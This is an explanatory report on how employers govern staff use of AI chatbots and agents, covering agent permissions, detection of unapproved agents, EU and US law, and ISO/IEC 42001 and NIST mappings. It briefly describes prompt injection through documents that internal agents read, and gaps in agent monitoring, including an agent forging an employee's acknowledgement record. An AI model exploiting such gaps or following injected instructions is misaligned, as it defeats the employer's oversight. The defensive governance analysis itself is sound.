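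**Approved agents and connectors.** A connector links an agent to another program, such as a calendar or a customer database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. IMDA advises companies to let agents use only connectors on an approved list. The drug maker MSD goes further and, by default, restricts agents built into a vendor's software to that vendor's own product, because their behaviour across several systems may not have been fully tested. The rule also covers AI features that vendors add to approved software without notice, since web filters miss them.

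**Least privilege.** An agent should have only the tools and data its task requires, and never more access than the person who authorises it. IMDA prefers controls that make an action impossible over instructions that forbid it. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, built its payroll agent this way. Before each monthly run, the human resources director chooses which records the agent may use and caps the total bank transfer. A secure part of the hardware holds the salaries and account numbers and does the calculations, so the agent never receives this data and cannot leak it.

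Another company in the framework, Stability Solutions, does nearly the opposite. It sells record-keeping technology and runs 26 internal agents that it has set up to reach as much information as possible. This lets them warn engineers when a planned upgrade clashes with a marketing campaign. The company restricts only the agent that talks to outsiders, which works from a selected set of data and receives questions after employees have vetted them. That protects against hostile visitors, but an attacker could still exploit the internal agents' broad access by placing a malicious instruction in a document they read.

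IMDA wants a person to approve actions that are irreversible, high-stakes or unusual, such as deleting data, making a payment or contacting outsiders. It is hard to do this without asking too often. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a command can be permanent for a project. If an approved command comes back with something suspicious attached, the agent has to ask again.

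Dayos, a business software company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60 per cent of requests alone, including password resets and access requests, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It is barred from the remaining 10 per cent, which includes changes to permissions. The boundary between the automatic and forbidden groups looks doubtful, because granting somebody access often means changing a permission.

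Reviewers also stop reading what they approve. IMDA suggests measuring how often they reject or change an action and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate and fast answers may mean they are approving requests without checking them. A good agent also gives reviewers little to reject, so both figures are ambiguous. An employer could learn more by occasionally sending reviewers a plainly wrong request and seeing who approves it.

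IMDA advises organisations to give each agent its own identity, link it to an accountable person, and record these details and the agent's permissions in a central list. Its framework also allows an agent to be linked to a supervising agent, which is useful only if the chain leads to a person. At PwC Singapore, where agents draft parts of internal reports, the owner of each use confirms that it is appropriate, a risk team advises on controls, and another team builds and monitors the system. Users must check drafts before relying on them. Employers also need a rule for when an owner leaves, or the agent may keep running with all the access that person gave it.

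As IMDA acknowledges, ordinary login systems are typically designed for one person with fixed permissions, and they do not yet work well when an agent acts for several people or starts other agents.

### Finding agents nobody approved

These rules apply only to agents the employer knows about. Canale and Soulis argue that the number of unknown agents and tools could grow quickly, because agents write unapproved scripts and automations, some of which can create more. In one illustration, each user's agent adds half an item a month, and existing items create new ones at a rate of 10 per cent a month. If the company removes 5 per cent a month, the total grows without limit. If it removes 15 per cent, the total settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten items per employee. Canale and Soulis chose these values to show the pattern and know of no measurement of how fast such tools multiply.

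Agents are harder to detect than chatbots. Network monitoring shows an encrypted connection but not which program opened it, and it shows nothing when the model runs on the laptop. An inventory of installed software misses an agent that an employee wrote in a few dozen lines of code. Monitoring what programs do doesn't reliably identify agents either, because ordinary developer tools also connect to the internet and run commands.

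Canale and Soulis wrote a free program, Agent Detector, that checks whether a program both connects to a known AI service and shows signs of acting on the computer. In a November 2026 study, they tested it on one Windows laptop with 12 artificial agents and nine harmless programs. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which ran the same scripts as the agents but contacted an ordinary website. They ran every test five times and used the majority result.

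| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless programs flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| List of known AI program names | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour rule for script-running programs | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour rule for any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector, ordinary user | 12 | 0 |
| Agent Detector, administrator | 11 | 0 |

Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins. The list of names missed these artificial agents because they were not commercial products, but it did find the real AI tools on the laptop.

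The researchers acknowledge that the perfect score for an ordinary user overstates how well Agent Detector works. It found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs. The researchers had also corrected the program after earlier rounds of the same tests, and each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting, while the evidence was fresh.

Under less favourable conditions, the program missed much more. In a test with an agent that connected only now and then, 15 of 40 scans at random moments (38 per cent) found it. Several AI services share internet addresses with unrelated websites, and the program can recognise them only while Windows stores the name linked to the address. Windows kept the name for less than a minute for OpenAI and for two to five minutes for three other services. The program normally scans once an hour, so it will usually miss an agent that opened its connection long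 before the scan. It also failed to find an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux system on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through an unlisted intermediary. Some use will therefore go undetected even on company-managed computers, and the program does not run on personal devices.

Agent Detector does not block the tools it finds. Canale and Soulis think blocking without good visibility pushes people towards channels that are harder to observe. The program never reads prompts or conversations. It shows the employee a notice that names the unapproved tool and links to the company's policy, and she must tick a box to close it. The notice returns at every scan that still finds the tool. The record of her click is weaker evidence than a signed attestation, because any program running under her account, including the agent, could write the same entry.

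## What the law requires of employers

In the European Union, an employer that wants to read employees' AI prompts needs a lawful reason, must warn staff first, and may need the agreement of its works council, the elected body that represents employees. EU law also requires employers to help staff understand AI and to protect personal data that staff enter into a chatbot. American employers face narrower rules that vary by sector, profession and state.

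### The AI literacy duty

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 4 binds providers, which develop AI systems or have them developed and market them under their own name, and deployers, which use AI systems under their own authority in a professional capacity. An employer that gives staff a chatbot is a deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced the article's original wording.

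| | From 2 February 2025 | From 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty** | Take measures to ensure, "to their best extent", a sufficient level of AI literacy | Take measures to support the development of AI literacy |
| **Level** | "Sufficient", which the Act did not define | No specific level guaranteed for any individual |
| **People covered** | Staff and others who use AI on the organisation's behalf | The same |
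| **What to consider** | Their knowledge and experience, the context, and the people affected | The same |

The original text required only an employer's best effort, so it never required every employee to pass a test. An authority could still have asked whether staff knew enough, but now it can ask only whether the employer took suitable measures. According to the regulation's preamble, a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller firms, though the preamble cites no figures. It still describes AI literacy as a strategic priority.

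The duty covers ordinary chatbot use. According to the European Commission's 2025 questions and answers, a company whose employees use ChatGPT to write advertising text or translate must comply, and should tell them about specific risks such as invented answers. Asking staff to read the tool's instructions may not be enough. Having a human reviewer does not remove the duty, because the reviewer also needs skills suited to the system. Employers need no certificate, AI officer or governance board, and can keep their own training records.

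*An operational framework for AI literacy in the workplace* (Velasco, Pal and Schneider, 2026) cites a version of these answers from 19 November 2025, eight months before the law's wording changed. The answer about ChatGPT should still hold, because the amendment did not change whom the duty covers. Germany's Bundesnetzagentur quotes the new text in its guidance and applies it to chatbots, regardless of an organisation's sector or size. The European Commission's *AI talent, skills and literacy* page uses the 2024 wording of the duty, so employers who rely on it will think the law is stricter than it is.

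### Who enforces it, and whether fines attach

National market surveillance authorities enforce Article 4 against ordinary employers. Their powers under the Act include requesting documents, evaluating systems and imposing fines, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). In Germany, the Bundesnetzagentur (2026) took on this role on 29 July 2026, when the country's implementing act came into force. It also receives complaints about breaches of the Act. Member states were due to adopt their rules on penalties by 2 August 2025, so Germany was almost a year late.

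Article 99 sets EU-wide maximum fines for the breaches it lists. A deployer that neglects its duties on high-risk systems, for example, can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Article 99 does not list breaches of Article 4. The law firm Crowell concluded from the Act's original text that it sets no specific penalty for them and leaves the matter to member states.

Article 99 of the EU AI Act obliges member states to set penalties for any infringement, and the amended version lets them choose among fines, warnings and non-monetary measures. The Commission said in 2025 that national authorities could penalise breaches of Article 4 under national law. An authority can therefore fine an employer for neglecting AI literacy only if its own country's law provides for it, and the amount may differ between countries.

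AI developers face a clearer threat of fines as employers. The Commission's AI Office supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying model, but it supervises an organisation using such a system only if that organisation is the developer or part of the same corporate group. The 2026 regulation allows the AI Office to impose fines on the Article 99 scale for breaches of any applicable provision, including those Article 99 does not list. OpenAI could therefore apparently face a fine from the AI Office for neglecting its own staff's AI literacy, whereas a bank that gives its staff ChatGPT is supervised by a national authority.

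Authorities seem unlikely to seek out employers with poor training courses. Ropes & Gray's *Five Takeaways from the EU Commission's AI Literacy Q&As* reports that a commissioner at the Irish regulator did not expect authorities to enforce the original AI literacy duty on its own. The European Commission thought penalties more likely after an incident caused by a lack of training.

Civil claims may be a greater risk to employers than fines. The AI Act creates no right to compensation, so injured people must sue under national law. The Bundesnetzagentur warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of a duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm. It advises employers to record what they taught, for how long and to whom. If the freezer company emailed 400 hospitals a wrong temperature from a chatbot, the claims for ruined samples would probably cost far more than any fine for poor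 training.

### Relief or an invitation to box-ticking

Supporters of the amendment see it as proportionate relief. In *EU AI Act* (2026), KI-Campus welcomed it as a pragmatic adjustment that keeps the duty, though KI-Campus provides AI courses and so had reason to want the duty kept. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) called the new duty "mandatory but measured", since in practice employers must document training and awareness programmes but need not certify each person's competence. That seems reasonable for a five-person firm that uses a chatbot to translate letters.

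The opposing worry is that an employer can now satisfy the law with records of a course that taught employees nothing. Velasco and colleagues give this some support. They know of no published evidence that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires, and they argue that training companies can sell courses that look compliant without testing whether anyone learned from them. But their warning about box-ticking is about certificates, which they want to delay until there is a validated way to measure learning. Their only comments on the amendment are that it reduces legal exposure and leaves the vagueness unresolved.

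The amendment probably weakened employers' duty only slightly in practice. The stricter wording applied for almost 18 months, but national authorities' power to enforce it began only on 2 August 2026, six days after the new wording replaced it. The old wording also left "sufficient" undefined, so an employer who wanted to do the minimum could already have met the duty with a slide show. However, the amendment removed the chance that a court would define "sufficient" and hold employers to that definition.

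The law firm CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, sets the same standard for employers as before. It treats a written policy, training records and clear rules on approved tools as the minimum, because an employer without a structured programme would struggle to defend itself after an accident.

### When AI judges people at work

The Act is much more demanding about high-risk systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes software that evaluates job applicants, informs decisions on promotion or dismissal, allocates tasks according to a person's behaviour or traits, or monitors performance. Under Article 26, an employer that uses such a system must:

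- follow the provider's instructions, and use relevant input data where it controls the input
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority
- monitor the system, and suspend its use and inform the provider if it presents a risk
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months
- inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using the system at work
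- tell applicants or other individuals when the system makes or assists decisions about them

The amendment did not change the duty to train overseers. Velasco and colleagues recommend three tiers of training, with overseers in the highest, above general staff and people who use particular AI systems in their jobs. They also recommend that employers assess overseers' competence at least once a year.

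These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III group and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that systems already on the market on the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

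A private employer could therefore buy a candidate-ranking program in November 2027 and avoid these duties as long as the program's design stays the same. That may not be long, since vendors often revise AI products. Employers and regulators may well disagree about whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

An employer can also take on a provider's heavier duties without meaning to. CMS gives the example of Microsoft's Copilot. If a recruiter uses it to translate or summarise CVs and then judges the candidates herself, her company remains a deployer of an ordinary tool. If a team uses it to build an agent that scores and ranks candidates, the company may become the provider of a high-risk system.

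The freezer company's service manager wanted a chatbot to rank 140 application letters, which could have put the company in the second case. The original vendor must normally help a new provider with documentation and technical access, but the Act exempts a vendor that has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The company could therefore have a provider's duties without the information it needs to fulfil them.

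Some workplace uses are already illegal. Since 2 February 2025, the Act has banned AI that infers emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. The consolidated text on Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* limits the definition to inferences from biometric data such as facial images, so the ban would cover guessing employees' moods from their faces on video calls, but probably not from their emails. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has also prohibited using AI to make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. For users, this ban covers only deliberate acts.

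### Labels on what staff publish

Article 50 of the Act sets transparency rules, most of which have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must ensure people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking. CMS reports that under the Commission's guidelines, a translation typically needs a mark as new content, while a grammar correction does not.

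Employers whose staff publish AI output must disclose deepfakes, meaning AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble real people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

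The freezer company could therefore send a customer an AI-written email without a label. It would probably have to label a realistic AI picture of its freezers in a real hospital's storeroom. A public notice about storing blood safely might concern the public interest, but it would not need a label if a technician checked the text and the company took responsibility for it. Most acceptable-use policies require staff to check AI output, and this can exempt an employer from labelling some texts if the employer can show that somebody did the checking.

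The rules for providers may also apply to an employer with its own AI portal. CMS warns that a company that builds a system on a vendor's model and puts it into service under its own name may itself have to mark the output.

### What data-protection law adds

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and continues to apply alongside the AI Act. Whenever staff put information about an identifiable person into a prompt for work, the employer needs a lawful basis for using it. Companies often rely on their legitimate interests, which they must weigh against the individual's rights, or on the need to perform a contract with that person. Employees' consent is rarely a sound basis, because people who fear for their jobs cannot refuse freely. Information about health, trade union membership and other sensitive matters needs a further justification, so an application letter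 that mentions an illness is harder to process lawfully than a business phone number.

A vendor that handles personal data on the employer's behalf is a "processor". Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that binds the vendor to follow the employer's instructions, keep the data secure and confidential, and delete or return it when the service ends. Enterprise accounts normally come with such a contract, but consumer accounts do not, and a vendor that trains on consumer chats uses the data for its own purposes. An employee who pastes a client list into a personal account may therefore put the employer in breach of the law, even if nobody reads the list.

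Employers must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to create a high risk for individuals. Article 35 gives the example of systematic automated evaluation that leads to decisions with significant effects on people, which is likely to cover ranking job applicants. From December 2027, public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers must also assess the effects of certain high-risk systems on fundamental rights. The 2026 amendment lets them refer to the data protection assessment where the two overlap, but CMS points out that they must still cover matters such as discrimination and access to justice.

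The GDPR also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they significantly affect someone. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a manager's signature may not prove human judgement if he approves a chatbot's shortlist of job applicants without reading their letters. An employer whose policy forbids relying "solely" on AI should therefore define what the human has to do.

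Testing a tool for bias can require data that the GDPR specially protects. The freezer company's reviewer might need applicants' ethnic origin to find out whether a ranking disadvantages some of them. The 2026 regulation lets deployers use such data in exceptional cases, if it is strictly necessary and synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

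### Reading employees' prompts

Prompts can reveal an employee's illness, money worries or opinion of her manager. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect the private life of an engineer whose employer had read his personal messages and dismissed him. The court told national judges to consider whether the employer gave notice beforehand, how far the monitoring went, what justified it, and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

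These questions favour limited logging of chatbot use. An employer can easily justify recording who used a tool and when. It needs a stronger reason to keep every prompt, and a stronger one still to let managers browse them. A scanner that flags payment card numbers intrudes less than a person who reads whole conversations.

In Germany, employers often have to negotiate with works councils as well, because the Works Constitution Act gives the councils a say over introducing technical systems that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. An enterprise chatbot that stores prompts under employees' names normally counts as such a system. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. The AI Act leaves these rights intact, since it expressly allows national laws and collective agreements that protect workers better.

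The Hamburg Labour Court decided an early case about ChatGPT on 16 January 2024. An employer had unblocked the chatbot and issued guidelines for its use at work, and staff used it through their browsers with their own accounts. The works council asked for an injunction to make the employer block ChatGPT and withdraw the guidelines.

The court refused, holding that the guidelines governed how employees did their work, which an employer may decide alone, and not their general conduct at the workplace, on which the works council has a say. The employer could not see into the private accounts, so it could not use ChatGPT to monitor anyone. Browser records could show who had visited the site, but an agreement with the works council already covered these records.

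This was a first-instance decision in urgent proceedings, so other courts need not follow it. Under its reasoning, an employer can avoid negotiating with the works council by leaving staff to use personal accounts, but it then loses control of its data. Buying an enterprise account gives the employer that control but probably requires the council's agreement. An employer can make negotiation easier by proposing from the start which logs it will keep, for how long, who may read them, and whether it may use them to discipline staff.

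### The United States

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4 of the EU AI Act. An executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but Velasco and colleagues point out that it does not require employers to take part. Employers' duties come mainly from laws that predate generative AI or cover only one sector, profession or state.

The federal HIPAA privacy rules require a hospital to have a specific contract with any vendor that handles patient information on its behalf, which rules out pasting patient records into a consumer chatbot. FINRA, the securities industry's self-regulatory body, reminded brokerage firms in June 2024 that its existing rules, including those on supervision and communications, apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology.

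Lawyers have more detailed guidance in the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024, which applies the association's model rules of professional conduct to generative AI. Lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits well enough to use it competently. They must also check its output, and how closely depends on the task. Before entering a client's information into a tool that learns from what users type, they need the client's informed consent, and a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

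Under the opinion, managing lawyers should also set clear policies and train their staff. Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge for the time they spend writing prompts and checking the output, but not for the time the tool saves. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets and enforces its own rules of conduct. Even so, a law firm that trained nobody would struggle to defend itself before a disciplinary body.

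US states have focused on employers' use of AI in decisions about workers. An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, requires employers to notify staff and applicants when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion, discipline and dismissal, and bars them from using AI in a way that discriminates against protected groups. California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect on 1 October 2025 and require employers to keep the related records for four years. Neither set of rules requires employers to teach staff how chatbots fail.

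American employers also have more freedom to read prompts. Federal law generally lets them monitor their own systems for business reasons or with employees' consent, which they usually obtain through a clause in the acceptable-use policy. New York requires employers to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring and obtain their acknowledgement. A company could therefore use the same prompt log in New York and Hamburg, provided it had signed notices in New York and, in most cases, an agreement with the works council in Hamburg.

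## How company rules match ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework

Employers can check their staff rules against two main voluntary texts. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and an outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets it. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST, describes results an organisation should aim for and has no certification.

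### A standard for the organisation, not the chatbot

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted the text unchanged as *IS/ISO/IEC 42001* (2024). The standard applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, including a company that only gives its staff a chatbot.

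ISO/IEC 42001 is a management-system standard, which means it sets requirements for how an organisation makes, checks and corrects its own rules. According to *ISO/IEC 42001*, a page from Denmark's standards body, Danish Standards, it follows a cycle of planning, doing, checking and acting, and does not examine the details of specific AI applications. The freezer company would plan by assessing its risks and writing a policy, then train staff and review proposed uses, audit itself, and fix what the audit found.

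The requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 are in clauses 4 to 10. An annex adds 38 controls, which are measures for dealing with particular risks, such as a process for reporting concerns. A company compares these controls with its own risks and writes a "statement of applicability" that justifies each one it includes or leaves out. The freezer company doesn't build AI, so it could probably leave out the controls on designing systems and preparing training data.

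A company applying ISO/IEC 42001 would first have to determine its role. Gierl (2026) says in *ISO 42001*, an article from the audit firm Schellman, that other ISO standards lack this step. A company that buys a chatbot for its staff is a customer and user of AI. If its developers then build an agent that answers customers' questions, it also becomes a provider, and several of the controls it left out become relevant.

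### What an auditor checks

Independent certification bodies, not ISO itself, certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, and accreditation bodies assess the certifiers. An auditor normally reads an organisation's documents first and then visits to see whether people follow them. Shorter surveillance audits follow in the next two years, and the whole process starts again in the third.

At the freezer company, the auditor would ask for the policy, the risk assessment and the statement of applicability. She might then pick ten uses from the register, ask for the assessment behind each, and ask a technician what the policy requires of him. If she discovered that a manager was judging technicians by the chatbot's complaint summaries, she would record a nonconformity. The company would then have to stop the practice, deal with the consequences, find the cause, look for similar cases elsewhere, and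 check that the fix worked.

However, she sees only a sample. Suppose 30 of the company's 1,000 employees paste client data into personal chatbots, and she interviews 20 people chosen at random. She has about a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.97²⁰) of interviewing at least one of the 30, and that person would still have to admit it.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate covers the part of the organisation that the company chose to put forward. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, announced in November 2024 that it had been certified for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. A year later it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. From this, a customer can tell that an outsider examined how AWS manages those four services, but not whether Amazon's office staff keep confidential information out of chatbots.

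The first certificates were issued before there were specific rules for their auditors. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems to the general rules for certifiers. *BS ISO/IEC 42006* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, explains that auditors need specific competence criteria because this certification market is new. ISO (2025) expects the rules to increase trust in certification results. AWS was certified eight months before the rules appeared. This doesn't mean its audit was poor, but a buyer comparing two certificates should check the date and certifier as well as the scope.

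ISO/IEC 42001 has not changed in substance since 2023. European standards bodies adopted it in 2026, but iTeh Standards' *SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001* (2026), a catalogue entry for the Slovenian edition, shows that they used the 2023 text. Its adoption as a European standard does not by itself mean that a certified employer complies with the EU's AI Act.

### The NIST framework and its generative AI profile

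The NIST framework, published in January 2023, has four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and training. Map covers understanding where an organisation uses AI and whom it could harm, Measure covers testing and tracking the risks, and Manage covers deciding how to respond to them.

The functions divide into 72 subcategories, each describing a result. In GOVERN 2.2, for example, the result is that an organisation's personnel and partners receive training in AI risk management that lets them do their jobs in line with its policies. The organisation decides how to achieve each result and whether to use the framework at all, since NIST's page *AI Risk Management Framework* describes it as intended for voluntary use.

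In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI (NIST AI 600-1), which suggests actions for some of the subcategories. NIST warns that not every action is relevant to every organisation, because many are for companies that develop models. An employer whose staff use another company's chatbot has to select the actions that apply to it. A company that says it "follows NIST" therefore means that it follows the actions it chose, and no outsider has checked this unless the company or a customer arranged it.

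Three of the actions in the profile deal directly with acceptable-use policies:

- Under GOVERN 1.4, an organisation should have transparent policies that address illegal uses.
- Under GOVERN 3.2, it should define acceptable use for different interfaces and ways of working with AI, including which kinds of query the tool should refuse.
- Under GOVERN 6.1, it should update the policy to cover proprietary and open-source tools, and contractors and consultants.

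The action on refusals goes further than most company policies, which tell staff what not to ask but don't restrict what the tool will answer. The freezer company forbade its service manager to use the chatbot to rank job applicants. To follow this action, it would also need to try to configure the chatbot to decline such requests.

### The revision of 2026

NIST is revising the framework because the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 told it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, according to *AI RMF 1.0*, an online version of the framework. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft of version 2.0 for public comment under a new name, the Super Intelligence Risk Management Framework. *AI Risk Management Framework Updated* (gHale, 2026), on the trade site ISSSource, reports that the US administration is trying to replace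 the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so the new name does not mean that the draft is about machines cleverer than people.

According to gHale, the draft keeps the four functions and the 72 subcategories, and organisations that already use version 1.0 will not need to make significant changes. It focuses more on generative AI and AI agents and clarifies organisations' roles. NIST is taking comments until 8 February 2027. Employers that let staff use agents have good reason to read the draft, since the 2024 profile was written when most staff used chatbots.

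ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework have diverged on climate change. NIST was instructed to delete references to it, while the Indian edition of ISO/IEC 42001 requires every organisation to determine whether climate change is relevant to its AI management. Neither position affects rules on what staff may paste into a chatbot.

### From company rule to public text

NIST has published a comparison of its framework with ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison is a useful start but needs checking, because it is based on the final draft of the ISO standard, mislabels at least one control and lists one subcategory twice. The table below starts from the company's rules instead. References beginning with "A" are to the ISO standard's annex of controls, and the rest are to its clauses.

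| Company rule | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST framework and profile | How well they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable-use policy | 5.2 on the AI policy, A.2 on its review and fit with other policies, A.9.2 on processes for responsible use | GOVERN 1.4, 3.2 and 6.1, with actions on acceptable-use policies | Closely |
| Training and awareness | 7.2 on competence, 7.3 on awareness | GOVERN 2.2, with no action in the profile | Closely in aim, but the employer must supply the content |
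| Named owners and committees | 5.3 and A.3.2 on roles | GOVERN 2.1 and 3.2 | Closely |
| Use review | 6.1.4, 8.4 and A.5 on impact assessment, A.9.4 on intended use | GOVERN 1.3 on risk tiers, MAP 1.1 on purpose and context | The public texts require more |
| Data tiers | A.7, mostly on data for building and running AI systems | MAP 4.1, on privacy and other people's rights | Company rules are more specific |
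| Approved tools and vendors | A.10.2 and A.10.3 on responsibilities and suppliers | GOVERN 6.1 and 6.2 on third parties | Closely, but companies name the products |
| Reporting of concerns | A.3.3 | GOVERN 2.1, with an action on whistleblowers | The public texts give more protection |
| Follow-up and revision | 9 and 10 on measurement, audit and improvement | MEASURE and MANAGE | The public texts require far more |

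### Policy, competence and roles

Company rules and ISO/IEC 42001 match closely on policy, but they use the word differently. In ISO/IEC 42001, a policy is an organisation's intentions and direction, as its top management formally expresses them. It must suit the organisation's purpose, give a framework for setting objectives, and include commitments to meet applicable requirements and keep improving. HSBC's published principles on data and AI are closer to this definition than a document that bans staff from pasting contracts into a chatbot is.

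An acceptable-use policy fits better under the control on processes for responsible use. The standard's guidance suggests that these processes cover required approvals, cost, approved sources and legal requirements. An employer that has only an acceptable-use policy would therefore need to add a short statement from its management. It would also need a process for exceptions, which many published templates lack.

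The ISO standard's competence requirement is looser than most employers' rules in one way and stricter in another. It accepts education, training or experience, so a company could exempt a data protection lawyer from the beginners' course if it kept evidence of what she knows. But a company that trains people to give them the competence they need must also evaluate whether the training was effective, and a list of people who finished the course doesn't show that.

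The awareness clause in ISO/IEC 42001 is close to what employees already sign in an attestation. It requires everyone who works under the organisation's control to know about the AI policy, how they contribute to managing AI well, and what happens if they don't conform.

GOVERN 2.2 covers training for an organisation's partners as well as its personnel. This is awkward for American employers that keep contractors' training short to avoid having them count as employees, but the framework sets no length, so a short course on the data rules would probably do. The profile gives little help with the content of such a course, because its training actions mostly concern where digital content comes from and how to tell whether a machine made it, rather than what an employee may paste into the tool, such as a customer list.

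Company rules match ISO/IEC 42001 and the NIST framework most easily on roles. Both call for documented responsibilities that people understand, and an employer with a register that names an owner for each use of generative AI already has much of what it needs.

### Where the data tiers come from

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor the NIST profile specifies which data employees may enter into which tool. The ISO standard's data controls cover the acquisition, quality, origin and preparation of data in an AI system. They are useful to a company that builds a model or connects one to its files, but they offer little guidance to an analyst deciding whether to enter a contract into an AI tool.

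The data tiers come from information security. ISO/IEC 27001, the standard for managing it, grew out of a 1995 British standard and took its present number in 2005. Governments had marked documents as secret long before, but ISO/IEC 27001 gave private companies a common reason to classify theirs. The 2022 edition has separate controls for acceptable use of information (5.10), classification (5.12), labelling (5.13) and preventing data leaks (8.12). These controls cover the acceptable-use policies, data tiers, sensitivity labels and data-loss prevention software that employers now apply to chatbots.

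ISO/IEC 27001 does not fix the number of classification tiers. Its companion guide, ISO/IEC 27002, gives an example with four, ranging from information whose disclosure does no harm to information whose disclosure threatens the organisation's survival. This is very close to the common scheme of public, internal, confidential and restricted.

ISO/IEC 27001 classifies information by its need for confidentiality, integrity and availability, which covers the harm if information is wrong or missing as well as if it is disclosed. Most employers' rules for generative AI have kept only the disclosure part. The freezer company's safety notice about storage temperatures is public, so the typical grid would let staff paste it into any chatbot and publish the rewritten version, even though a wrong number could ruin hospitals' samples. A scheme that kept the full test would leave the notice in the public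 tier for disclosure but mark it as high for accuracy, so somebody would have to compare every figure with the original before it went out.

A company with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate can adopt ISO/IEC 42001 more easily because the two standards share a structure and many clause numbers. It can extend its existing procedures for audits, document control and management review to cover AI. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 also refers readers to ISO/IEC 27001 for managing security incidents.

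Company rules are also more specific about tools than the standard or the framework. The NIST profile recommends keeping lists of approved technologies and providers, and checking vendors for AI features embedded in other software. Only the employer can specify that staff may use Microsoft 365 Copilot but not Microsoft Copilot. Such details go out of date within months, so they are better kept out of ISO/IEC 42001, which has not changed since 2023.

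### Impact, measurement and improvement

A use review normally starts with an employee's request. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 is wider, covering possible effects on individuals, groups and society from both intended use and foreseeable misuse. The organisation must repeat the assessment at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes.

Foreseeable misuse matters most for ordinary office tools. When the freezer company approved monthly summaries of customer complaints, its reviewer checked the stated purpose. If she had also assessed misuse, she would have asked what else a manager might do with a list of complaints that names technicians, and she could have removed the names at the start. The NIST profile addresses the same problem once a tool is in use, by suggesting warning systems that show when people use it in a new domain, where the earlier assumptions may no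 longer hold. Few employers could detect such changes automatically, but asking each owner in the register about them every quarter would catch some.

The reporting controls also go beyond most acceptable-use policies, which give an address for reports and threaten discipline. ISO's guidance calls for confidential or anonymous channels, qualified people with powers to investigate, a timely response, and protection from reprisals. NIST's action is narrower and protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe that the organisation is breaking the law or endangering the public. Neither text clearly protects an employee who reports that she pasted the wrong file into a chatbot.

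The ISO guidance on suppliers may expect too much of small customers. It says an organisation should require a vendor to correct a system that does not perform as intended. A bank can do that, but the freezer company can only complain and, if that fails, stop using the product. The NIST profile has more practical advice for such a customer, such as rehearsing its response to a vendor's failure, planning fallbacks that may include doing the work by hand, and negotiating for notice of serious incidents.

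Measurement is the largest gap. ISO/IEC 42001 requires objectives that are measurable where practicable, with a named person, a deadline and a method of evaluation. An acceptable-use policy contains only duties, such as "check the output". Suppose the freezer company sets an objective that fewer than 1 in 100 chatbot-drafted replies to customers should contain a factual error after a technician has checked them. Finding no errors in a random sample of 100 replies would not be enough to show that it had met the objective, because the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, where *n* is the sample size, or 3 per cent here. The company would need about 300 replies without errors to be reasonably confident. This sampling would take a few days of somebody's time each year and would show whether the checking rule works.

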